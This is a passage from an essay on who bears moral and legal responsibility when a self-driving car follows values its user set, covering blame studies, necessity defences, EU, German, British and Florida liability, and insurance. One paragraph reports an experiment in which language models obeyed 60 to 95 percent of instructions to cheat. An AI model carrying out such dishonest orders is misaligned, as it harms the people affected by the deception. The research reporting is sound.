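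Having time to think therefore counts in favor of some drivers and against others. It helps Anna if she used it to consider people outside the car. It counts against Victor, and against a driver whose car would certainly kill a pedestrian to spare her a 6 percent risk, because neither can blame panic. Someone who rushed through the questionnaire while waiting for the keys can't blame panic either, but also can't take credit for having been careful.

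### Etienne's broken chain

The philosopher Hubert Etienne thinks human drivers, not cars, should make such decisions. According to Rigley (2022), Etienne argues in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* that autonomous systems are not moral agents, so the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when they apply automated ethical decisions. He mainly criticizes the Moral Machine experiment, but his argument would also apply to Riehle's machine.

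Etienne seems right that a car is not a moral agent, but a chain of responsibility can run through things that aren't moral agents. A man who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens his door is responsible for the death of a visitor it kills, even if he is asleep when it fires. He is responsible because the gun does what he set it up to do. Anna's car also does what she arranged, but Ben could barely have predicted what his car does, so Etienne's worry is much more serious for Ben.

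Other philosophers, whose work Danaher surveys, compare users of autonomous machines to people who supervise employees or keep trained animals. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite because she failed to train or restrain the dog, not because she chose whom it bit. If this comparison fits Ben, he is responsible for putting the machine on the road, as any owner of a self-driving car would be.

The difference between Anna and Ben also creates a bad incentive. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma*, a forum post, objects that developers could have bad incentives if a taxi becomes responsible in their place when it meets something they didn't explicitly program it for, such as an unusually painted crosswalk. Drivers could have bad incentives too. If a driver bears less responsibility when the machine fills in more of her values, a driver who wants an excuse has a reason to choose the machine whose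 workings she understands least.

### Vague instructions and cheating

An experiment on lying suggests that many people would take such an excuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people roll a die in private, ten times each. Each roll paid the reported number in cents, so people could gain by lying. Some reported their rolls themselves, and the others used one of three ways to instruct a machine to report for them. The table's last column gives the nearest equivalent in a car.

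| Who reported | How people gave instructions | Honest (about) | Nearest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | None needed | 95% | Steering by hand |
| A machine | Stated which number to report for each of the six rolls | 75% | A rule in words, like Anna's |
| A machine | Picked one of three sets of training examples | 50% | A questionnaire, like Ben's |
| A machine | Turned a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% | A slider between other people's safety and one's own |

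In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was about the same as in the first study.

People seem to have understood what the machines would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a machine would report after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. The researchers favour the explanation that vaguer instructions let people profit from a lie without having to tell the machine to lie. They advise designers to avoid controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. A badly designed version of Riehle's machine might give drivers a new excuse, although he meant it to take one away.

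In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. This supports making drivers say in words whom the car should hit, or at least having the car state what a slider position means.

Köbis and colleagues also passed instructions to other people and to language models. People followed about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the models followed about 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. Newer models may refuse more often, but the difference matters for cars because a chauffeur would probably refuse an order to run over strangers to save his employer from a bruise, while a car would carry it out unless somebody had built it not to.

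The percentages shouldn't be applied to drivers. Nobody could earn more than 60 cents, and the money was certain, whereas Anna's setting will probably never decide anything. Misreporting a die roll is also plainly dishonest, while a driver who turns a slider towards herself may sincerely believe that she is entitled to. Deciding in advance made people more considerate in de Melo and colleagues' air-conditioner experiment, but people who wrote rules in advance for reporting the die roll were less honest than those who reported it themselves. So acting through a machine can make people behave better or worse, and neither experiment shows what they would do when lives are at stake.

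### Whom people blame

McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, come closest to testing blame for a driver who chose her car's setting. Participants read about a crash that killed either the driver or two construction workers. The driver was steering an ordinary car, or had bought a self-driving one that either she or the manufacturer had programmed. These differences affected how responsible participants thought the driver was. The researchers conclude that such judgments depend heavily on whether a person acted and whether she did the harm or merely allowed it. This suggests that people would hold Anna more responsible than Clara, but the comparison doesn't show how they would judge Ben.

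Other studies suggest that people blame users who had no control. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study with participants from China and South Korea, compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could steer, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the people using driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, though they didn't think those people had more control over the driving. Riehle would presumably disagree about the robotaxi, since he has written that a person who hires one is hiring the company that runs it.

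Studies of partly automated cars show a similar result. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. Young's *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (2022) describes another study in which drivers got most of the blame for crashes that, in the researchers' view, they couldn't reasonably have avoided. When the car was fully autonomous, people blamed the manufacturer. What the driver could have known can also affect blame. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that an unusual result in one scenario depended on how far the human driver could have foreseen the incident.

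Some people blame the machine itself, as Riehle feared. Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*, presents a student project in which 420 Germans read about a car that either hit a pedestrian or swerved and killed its driver. About 44 percent held a self-driving car morally responsible, compared with about 58 percent for a human driver. The questionnaire didn't let people name the owner or the manufacturer, so some may have blamed the car only because they couldn't choose either of those.

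These results help predict whom the public will blame after a crash, but they don't show who deserves blame. If people tend to blame users who couldn't have prevented anything, a questionnaire with Ben's name on it would probably strengthen that tendency.

### Whether a gap can be welcome

Danaher questions Riehle's underlying assumption that somebody ought to carry the responsibility. He calls a choice tragic when two obligations conflict and the chooser must fail one of them. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels that she has wronged the other. Danaher counts dilemmas for self-driving cars among the standard examples of tragic choices.

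Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can convince themselves that the choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Handing it over usually just burdens another person. A machine presumably feels no guilt, so giving it the choice could relieve everyone, but only if we don't then look for a human to blame. For this reason, he thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome.

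Riehle's machine would lose this advantage. It makes Anna face the choice between the old lady and the children in advance, then tells her after the crash that the choice was hers. Danaher accepts that a machine can make tragic choices harder to ignore, and suggests that designers might sometimes prefer one that hides how it weighs people. A driver who would rather not know could ask for such a machine.

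The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegating a choice reduces anyone's responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget, he argues, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He argues that the farmers may be entirely right to ask, and that they aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. That seems right for the farmers, who both agreed to the arbitrator, but the old lady never agreed to let Anna's car decide.

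Danaher's argument also covers only tragic choices, in which a person faces two obligations of similar weight. A driver who would let a stranger die to avoid a 2 percent risk to herself doesn't face such a choice, and there is no reason to spare her the blame. Danaher wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice to a machine, whether it is tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of human agency. Software errors probably cause far more crashes than dilemmas do, and few of them would involve a tragic choice.

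In a truly tragic case, Danaher would have a public insurance fund compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable. The fund would pay for the old lady's funeral and cover her family's losses. Her daughter might still want someone to explain why the car turned towards her mother. Anna or a minister who had approved a public rule could explain it, but Ben would have to ask the manufacturer.

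## Who is legally liable when the encoded values cause harm

A family that has lost someone to a self-driving car can ask the law for punishment, for money, or for both. Deciding what they should get involves four separate questions:

- Is anyone guilty of a crime?
- Does the car's user or keeper have to pay compensation? (The keeper is the person who runs the car, usually its owner.)
- Does the manufacturer have to pay because the car was defective?
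- Which insurer pays, and can it recover the money from somebody else?

Suppose Anna is asleep, alone in her self-driving car, and has set her ethical knob to 0.95. A man is in the road. Staying on course will certainly kill him, while swerving has a 10 percent chance of killing her. At that setting, the car stays on course and kills him.

### Three kinds of car

Contissa and colleagues start with criminal law. In their three standard dilemmas, they compare a human driver who did nothing to create the danger, a car that its manufacturer programmed in advance, and a car with a knob.

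| Who may die | Human driver stays on course | Manufacturer programs the car to stay on course | Passenger sets a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Justified, because the law condemns killing more than letting die | Doubtful | The setting has no effect, and the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian or the person in the car | Justified by necessity | Lawful only where necessity covers people who aren't in danger themselves | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |
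| Several pedestrians or the person in the car | Justified by necessity | Not justified in any legal system | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |

Necessity is a legal defence that may justify or excuse harming someone to avert a serious present danger. On this analysis, a driver may use it even if she kills several pedestrians to save herself, but a manufacturer that programs a car to make that choice for her may not. The knob therefore has a legal purpose as well as a moral one, because it gives the decision to the only person the defence might protect.

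Legal systems define necessity differently, but Contissa and colleagues find two requirements in common. The person who acts must face a present danger of serious bodily harm, which she didn't voluntarily cause and can't avoid in another way. Her act must also be proportionate to that danger.

A programmer at a desk isn't in danger. Some legal systems extend the defence to people who act to save others, but it is controversial whether this covers killing. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who rejects programming cars to minimise deaths because he argues that the law doesn't generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. If he is right, a manufacturer faces legal risk whatever it programs for a choice between one pedestrian and one passenger, because either choice of victim is arbitrary.

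The knob removes another advantage that human drivers have. A driver with several pedestrians ahead and one passer-by to the side can say that she merely failed to swerve, but Anna can't, because she chose her setting deliberately in advance. Her planning may also prevent her from claiming that she acted in an emergency.

### A danger that hadn't arisen yet

Nothing threatened Anna when she turned the knob to 0.95, months before the crash. Contissa and colleagues think the defense of necessity may still apply, because she anticipated this kind of danger when she chose the setting. Criminal lawyers face a similar problem with devices that homeowners install against burglars, and many ask whether an attack is under way when the device goes off. By that test, the time between Anna's choice and the crash doesn't matter, because her car acts on the setting during the emergency.

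Whether this is enough depends on why the law spares people who act out of necessity. The German Criminal Code distinguishes two reasons. Section 34 justifies an act, making it lawful, if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. Section 35 excuses a person who averts a present danger to the life, limb or freedom of herself, a relative or another person close to her. Her act remains unlawful, but she is not punished.

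Anna can't use section 34, because her life doesn't outweigh the pedestrian's. Section 35 suits her better, but it excuses people partly because we can't expect them to think clearly or behave heroically when facing death. That reason doesn't fit Anna, who chose her setting on a quiet evening and slept through the crash. Another reason for the excuse is that the law shouldn't demand that people die for strangers, however long they have had to think about it. That would help her if swerving meant certain death, but it is much less convincing when the risk is 10 percent.

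The excuse in Section 35 covers only the person in danger and those close to her, so a carmaker that supplied the egoistic mode couldn't rely on it either.

German lawyers have discussed such cases for more than a century. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and can only steer towards one victim or another. Kohler thought the law should certainly not punish the driver. In 1951, Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a passenger train, killing three workers on a siding. Welzel didn't consider the official culpable.

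Both men were asking whether to punish one person for a decision made in an emergency. The German ethics commission warned in 2017 that such judgments can't readily be turned into rules for software. It said that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably, and that courts reach this conclusion afterwards from the special circumstances of the case. Anna's setting has the same problem, because she chose it before any such circumstances existed.

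English courts have been stricter. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a companion for food, although the sailors believed everyone would otherwise starve. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although it knew the weaker twin would die, because both would soon have died without the operation.

The surgeons planned that operation, so deciding in advance doesn't always rule out the defence. But the weaker twin had only months to live, her sister couldn't survive while joined to her, and judges had examined the evidence first. The man in front of Anna's car was not otherwise about to die, and no public authority had approved her setting for such a case.

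*Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* (2018) explains that Santoni de Sio turned to the law of necessity because he hoped that people who disagree about ethics might still agree on its answers. That may be optimistic, because the rules differ between countries. Still, the English cases give little support to a private person who wants to choose an innocent victim.

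Anna's defence also has a simpler weakness, which is that nothing in this crash threatens her as long as the car stays on course. She would be in danger only if it swerved to spare the man. A starving sailor will die unless he acts, but here Anna's own car creates the danger, and her setting puts all of it on the man. Necessity would fit more naturally if a lorry were about to hit her and her car could escape only by running the man down.

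### How selfish a setting may be

Even if the danger counts as present, killing the man must be proportionate to it. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the result of a 0.95 setting, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

A legislature could set the limit in terms of risk. If it allowed a car to kill a pedestrian only when the passenger would otherwise face at least a 50% chance of dying, the knob could go no higher than 0.667. If a 25% chance were enough, the knob could go up to 0.8. The European approval rules, which forbid ranking people outside a car below those inside, in effect limit it to 0.5.

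A fixed limit would be fairer to Anna than letting a court decide after a crash, because she would know beforehand which settings she could go to prison for. It would also be easier to enforce, since the manufacturer could build it into the knob.

### Whether Anna intended to kill anyone

Anna needs a defence only if prosecutors can prove that she committed a crime. In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. If the defendant had a different aim, a jury may find that intention only if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of her actions and she knew it. When Anna chose 0.95, her car was probably never going to kill anybody, so a murder conviction seems unlikely.

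A prosecutor could answer that Anna's intention was conditional. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would shoot only if the driver resisted had the intent required by the federal carjacking law. Anna also decided that somebody would die if certain conditions arose. But she was only going to work and, unlike a carjacker, did not set out to confront anyone.

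German law makes intent easier to prove, because it treats a death as intended if the person considered it possible and accepted it, even if she didn't want it. If a screen told Anna that her setting would kill a pedestrian to spare her a 6 percent risk, and she pressed "confirm", that would be strong evidence of intent. She could reply that she never believed it would happen. If the court accepted this, she would be negligent at most, and negligent homicide seems the more likely charge.

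Ben would be harder to convict of either crime because the software inferred his weights from a hundred answers, and he never saw a rule that he could accept or reject.

### What the carmaker still answers for

Riehle expected carmakers to like his machine because it might spare them lawsuits. Contissa and colleagues are somewhat more cautious. They think that a carmaker whose customers set the knob would in principle have no liabilities beyond those it already has for ordinary cars, with an exception for unlawful settings. That leaves at least three ways to lose a lawsuit:

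- The brakes, sensors or driving software may fail, in which case the customer's values are no excuse.
- The machine may encode the values wrongly. If a programming error reverses the scale, a driver who asked for an altruistic car gets an egoistic one, and the carmaker can't say that she chose the result.
- The knob may let the customer choose something illegal. Contissa and colleagues, following Lin, would then hold both the customer and the manufacturer liable.

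The exception for unlawful settings matters most for extreme settings like Anna's, which are also the most likely to lead to lawsuits against a carmaker. A cautious carmaker would limit the knob to clearly lawful settings. It would then face fewer lawsuits, but mainly because drivers could no longer make the most dangerous choices.

### Telling a faithful encoding from a faulty one

With a knob, a court could probably find out whether the car did what its user asked. It would need a record of the setting and the risks the car estimated just before the crash. If the knob was set to 0.95 and the estimates were reasonable, the car followed Anna's instruction. The court could also use the record to tell whether her selfishness made a difference, since a car on the impartial setting would have swerved.

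Ben's machine is harder to check because nobody wrote down the value it was supposed to copy. Suppose the software estimated that Ben gives his own life a weight of 0.58, with a standard error of 0.05. The car would have swerved at any weight below 0.55, but at 0.58 it stayed on course and killed a pedestrian. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 27 percent chance that Ben's true weight was below 0.55, in which case a machine that copied it accurately would have swerved.

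A civil court usually decides by what is more likely than not, so on these figures it would treat the encoding as faithful, even though there was a more than one in four chance that it wasn't. Asking Ben wouldn't settle the matter, because he now has a good reason to say he would have swerved, and people's answers to such questions change even when nothing depends on them.

The pedestrian's family can argue that the car was unsafe even if it copied Ben's values perfectly. The accuracy of the copy matters more when Ben and the carmaker argue about which of them should pay.

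### German keeper liability

In Germany, the family of the man Anna's car killed would have a fairly easy claim against her as the car's keeper. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper must pay compensation if the car kills or injures someone while in operation, even if she did nothing wrong, unless the cause was force majeure. For self-driving cars, the law caps this liability at 10 million euros for all the deaths and injuries in one event. Compulsory insurance would normally cover the claim.

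Keeper liability is meant to spare injured people from having to prove fault. A 2026 government bill would introduce it for e-scooters to make claims easier (Hausding, 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*).

Anna's setting therefore makes little difference to this claim. She would owe the family the same compensation if her car had been on the impartial setting and its brakes had failed. The setting would matter if the family also sued her for fault, because fault-based liability has no cap.

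A self-driving car in Germany must also have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. The law gives her some of the driver's old tasks, but not the task of choosing the car's values. She couldn't have chosen between Anna and the man in the last half-second, so she would be liable only for her own mistakes, such as ignoring a warning about a broken sensor.

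### The EU's new product liability rules

The family could also sue the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, covers software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the developer of a program, including an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. So a firm that designed the moral questionnaire for a carmaker could be liable too, as could a firm that sold Riehle's phone app for robotaxi passengers.

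The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to adopt them. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date a day earlier, since the original text said "after 9 December". If Anna's car had reached the market before 9 December, the old rules would still apply to it.

Germany has adopted its version, which covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The German parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group confirms that the law passed (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

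Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A car that accepts a setting of 0.95 breaks the EU's approval rules. If the family could show this, a court would presume the car was defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Anna's part in the death wouldn't reduce the family's claim, because a manufacturer owes injured people the full amount even when somebody else helped cause the harm. The manufacturer could only try to recover some of the money from her afterwards.

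The manufacturer might say that Anna changed the product by turning the knob. The German law shifts liability to people who substantially modify a product, but the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains that this applies to whoever puts the modified product on the market. Anna only used a control that the manufacturer built in.

The law also considers that manufacturers keep some control over their products through software updates. A carmaker that learned its egoistic mode was killing people and left it in place couldn't easily excuse itself by saying the car had left the factory years before.

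To prove that a machine like Ben's was faulty, a family would need files that only the manufacturer has. A German court can order a company to disclose such evidence, and the Social Democrats say they extended this disclosure duty to the authorities that monitor products on the market.

Experts at a hearing in April disagreed about whether this is enough, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Felix Methmann, of the federation of consumer organisations, wanted injured people to have a right to the evidence before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this, because a company that expects a court order already has reason to show its evidence early to discourage a hopeless lawsuit. Business representatives worried about trade secrets. Ben might worry that the file would also contain his answers about whose lives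 matter more.

If the aim is to spare carmakers lawsuits, an ethics setting required by the state may work better than Riehle's machine. The directive exempts a manufacturer if the product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. A carmaker that had followed a mandatory setting could use that exemption, but one that had followed Anna's wishes couldn't.

### Britain and the user-in-charge

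In Britain, the family would probably go to an insurer first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victims, so the family would not have to prove that Anna did anything wrong. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The family might get less if the man was partly to blame. English courts once held a pedestrian 80 percent responsible for his injuries because he had crossed against the lights. But they also expect a lot from drivers, because they see cars as potentially dangerous weapons.

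Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and could take control but isn't driving. With some exceptions, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. An authorised company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must make sure the car keeps driving safely and legally. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime. Most of this system was not yet in operation in 2026, and the government planned to have it running in the second half of 2027.

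A user-in-charge must respond to the car's requests to take over, so Anna couldn't sleep in that role. If her car never needed anyone to take over, she would be a passenger, and a licensed operator would have to oversee the journey. Neither role fits someone who decided months earlier whom the car should hit.

To charge Anna as a user-in-charge, a prosecutor would have to argue that choosing the setting was a separate act, outside the immunity for how the car drives. If the court disagreed, the company would be responsible for values that Anna had supplied, which is the reverse of what Riehle wants. If the court agreed, Anna would have less protection than a neighbour whose car had no such setting, which could be a reason not to buy a car with one.

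The regulator would probably also refuse to authorise a car that accepts a setting of 0.95. Under the Act, self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver who had time to think would probably accept a 10 percent risk to avoid certainly killing someone.

### Florida and the Tesla verdict

American rules vary by state, and one of the largest recent verdicts comes from Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

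McGee was careless. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that he was pressing the accelerator on a road unsuited to Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, it had disabled Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention, but each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

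Even so, in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded Benavides' estate $19.5 million and Angulo $23.1 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and done more to make drivers pay attention. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most earlier fatal crashes with Autopilot had killed the drivers. It is harder for a carmaker to win by blaming the driver when the victim is a bystander, like the man in front of Anna's car.

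The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (Stempel, 2026) quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In September, the victims' side told the appeals court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

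*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The Chamber argues that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented McGee's crash.

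A carmaker that sold Anna her knob would be in a weaker position than Tesla, because McGee ignored Tesla's instructions while Anna used the knob exactly as its designers intended. An ordinary consumer probably doesn't expect a car to kill a man to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk. The manufacturer could also have chosen a safer design, a knob that stops at 0.5, for almost no extra cost.

Warning Anna about extreme settings could hurt the carmaker too. If the company warns her on screen that her car will kill a pedestrian to protect her from a small risk, neither of them can later claim not to have known. A jury might see the warning as proof that the company knowingly sold a deadly option, and consider punitive damages.

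Blaming Anna could still save the carmaker money in Florida, where a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation. If a jury valued the family's loss at $10 million and held Anna 40 percent responsible, the carmaker would owe $6 million. Under the EU directive, it would have to compensate the family for the full loss and then seek Anna's share from her.

Anna might contest even that share. Florida's traffic law treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while it is engaged, which makes sense for a passenger who only typed in a destination. But the software would also be the operator while it carried out Anna's instruction about whom to endanger. The family could still argue that she was negligent in choosing the setting, but a court would have to decide whether a passenger can be negligent in choosing values.

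### Higher premiums for selfish settings

Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more, or cover less, if a passenger sets the knob to favour herself. An egoistic setting makes the car more likely to injure somebody outside, so the insurer can expect to pay more claims. Insurers already charge young drivers more for a similar reason. In theory, the surcharge could also discourage selfish settings without forbidding them, which might reduce the collective harm that Gogoll and Müller fear.

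The extra premium for an egoistic setting would probably be too small to discourage many people. Suppose that each year one car in 100,000 gets into a crash in which an egoistic setting kills someone whom an impartial setting would have spared, and that the insurer pays £1 million for each death. The extra claims would cost £10 per car each year, and many people would pay that for a car that puts them first. An insurer would also struggle to work out the true figure, because such rare crashes would give it few claims to learn from.

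Covering less would be worse, since the pedestrian's family might then receive no compensation. This problem already exists in German law, where a liability insurer doesn't have to cover harm that a policyholder caused intentionally and unlawfully. If a court decided that Anna had accepted the pedestrian's death, his family might have to turn to a compensation fund.

Premiums could also encourage the wrong behaviour. An insurer that covers only harm to other people pays nothing when Anna dies alone in her car. It would therefore offer the lowest premium for the most altruistic setting, under which her car would kill her to spare a stranger a tiny risk. Poorer drivers would have a reason to choose that setting, which richer drivers could pay to avoid. Britain's 2018 Act reduces this problem because the insurer must normally compensate the insured person in the car as well.

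Compensation also varies with the victim. Courts often award much less for the death of a retired person with no dependants than for the death of a parent with a good salary. If an insurer based premiums for Riehle's full machine on expected claims, it would therefore give a discount to a driver who would rather hit the old lady than a working father. European approval rules forbid cars to weigh people by personal characteristics, but the discount would apply wherever such a setting was legal.

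Insurers would need to know each driver's setting to charge for it, and the setting would reveal the driver's moral views. If drivers could adjust the setting with a knob for each trip, a mother who turned it towards protecting passengers whenever her child was on board would pay more for those trips, and she might reasonably resent a surcharge for protecting her child.

It is also unclear whose premium should rise. Where the law lets victims or their insurers recover from the manufacturer, the manufacturer's insurer would bear much of the cost of Anna's setting. That insurer could refuse to cover any car with an egoistic mode, and Anna then couldn't get the setting even by paying a higher premium.
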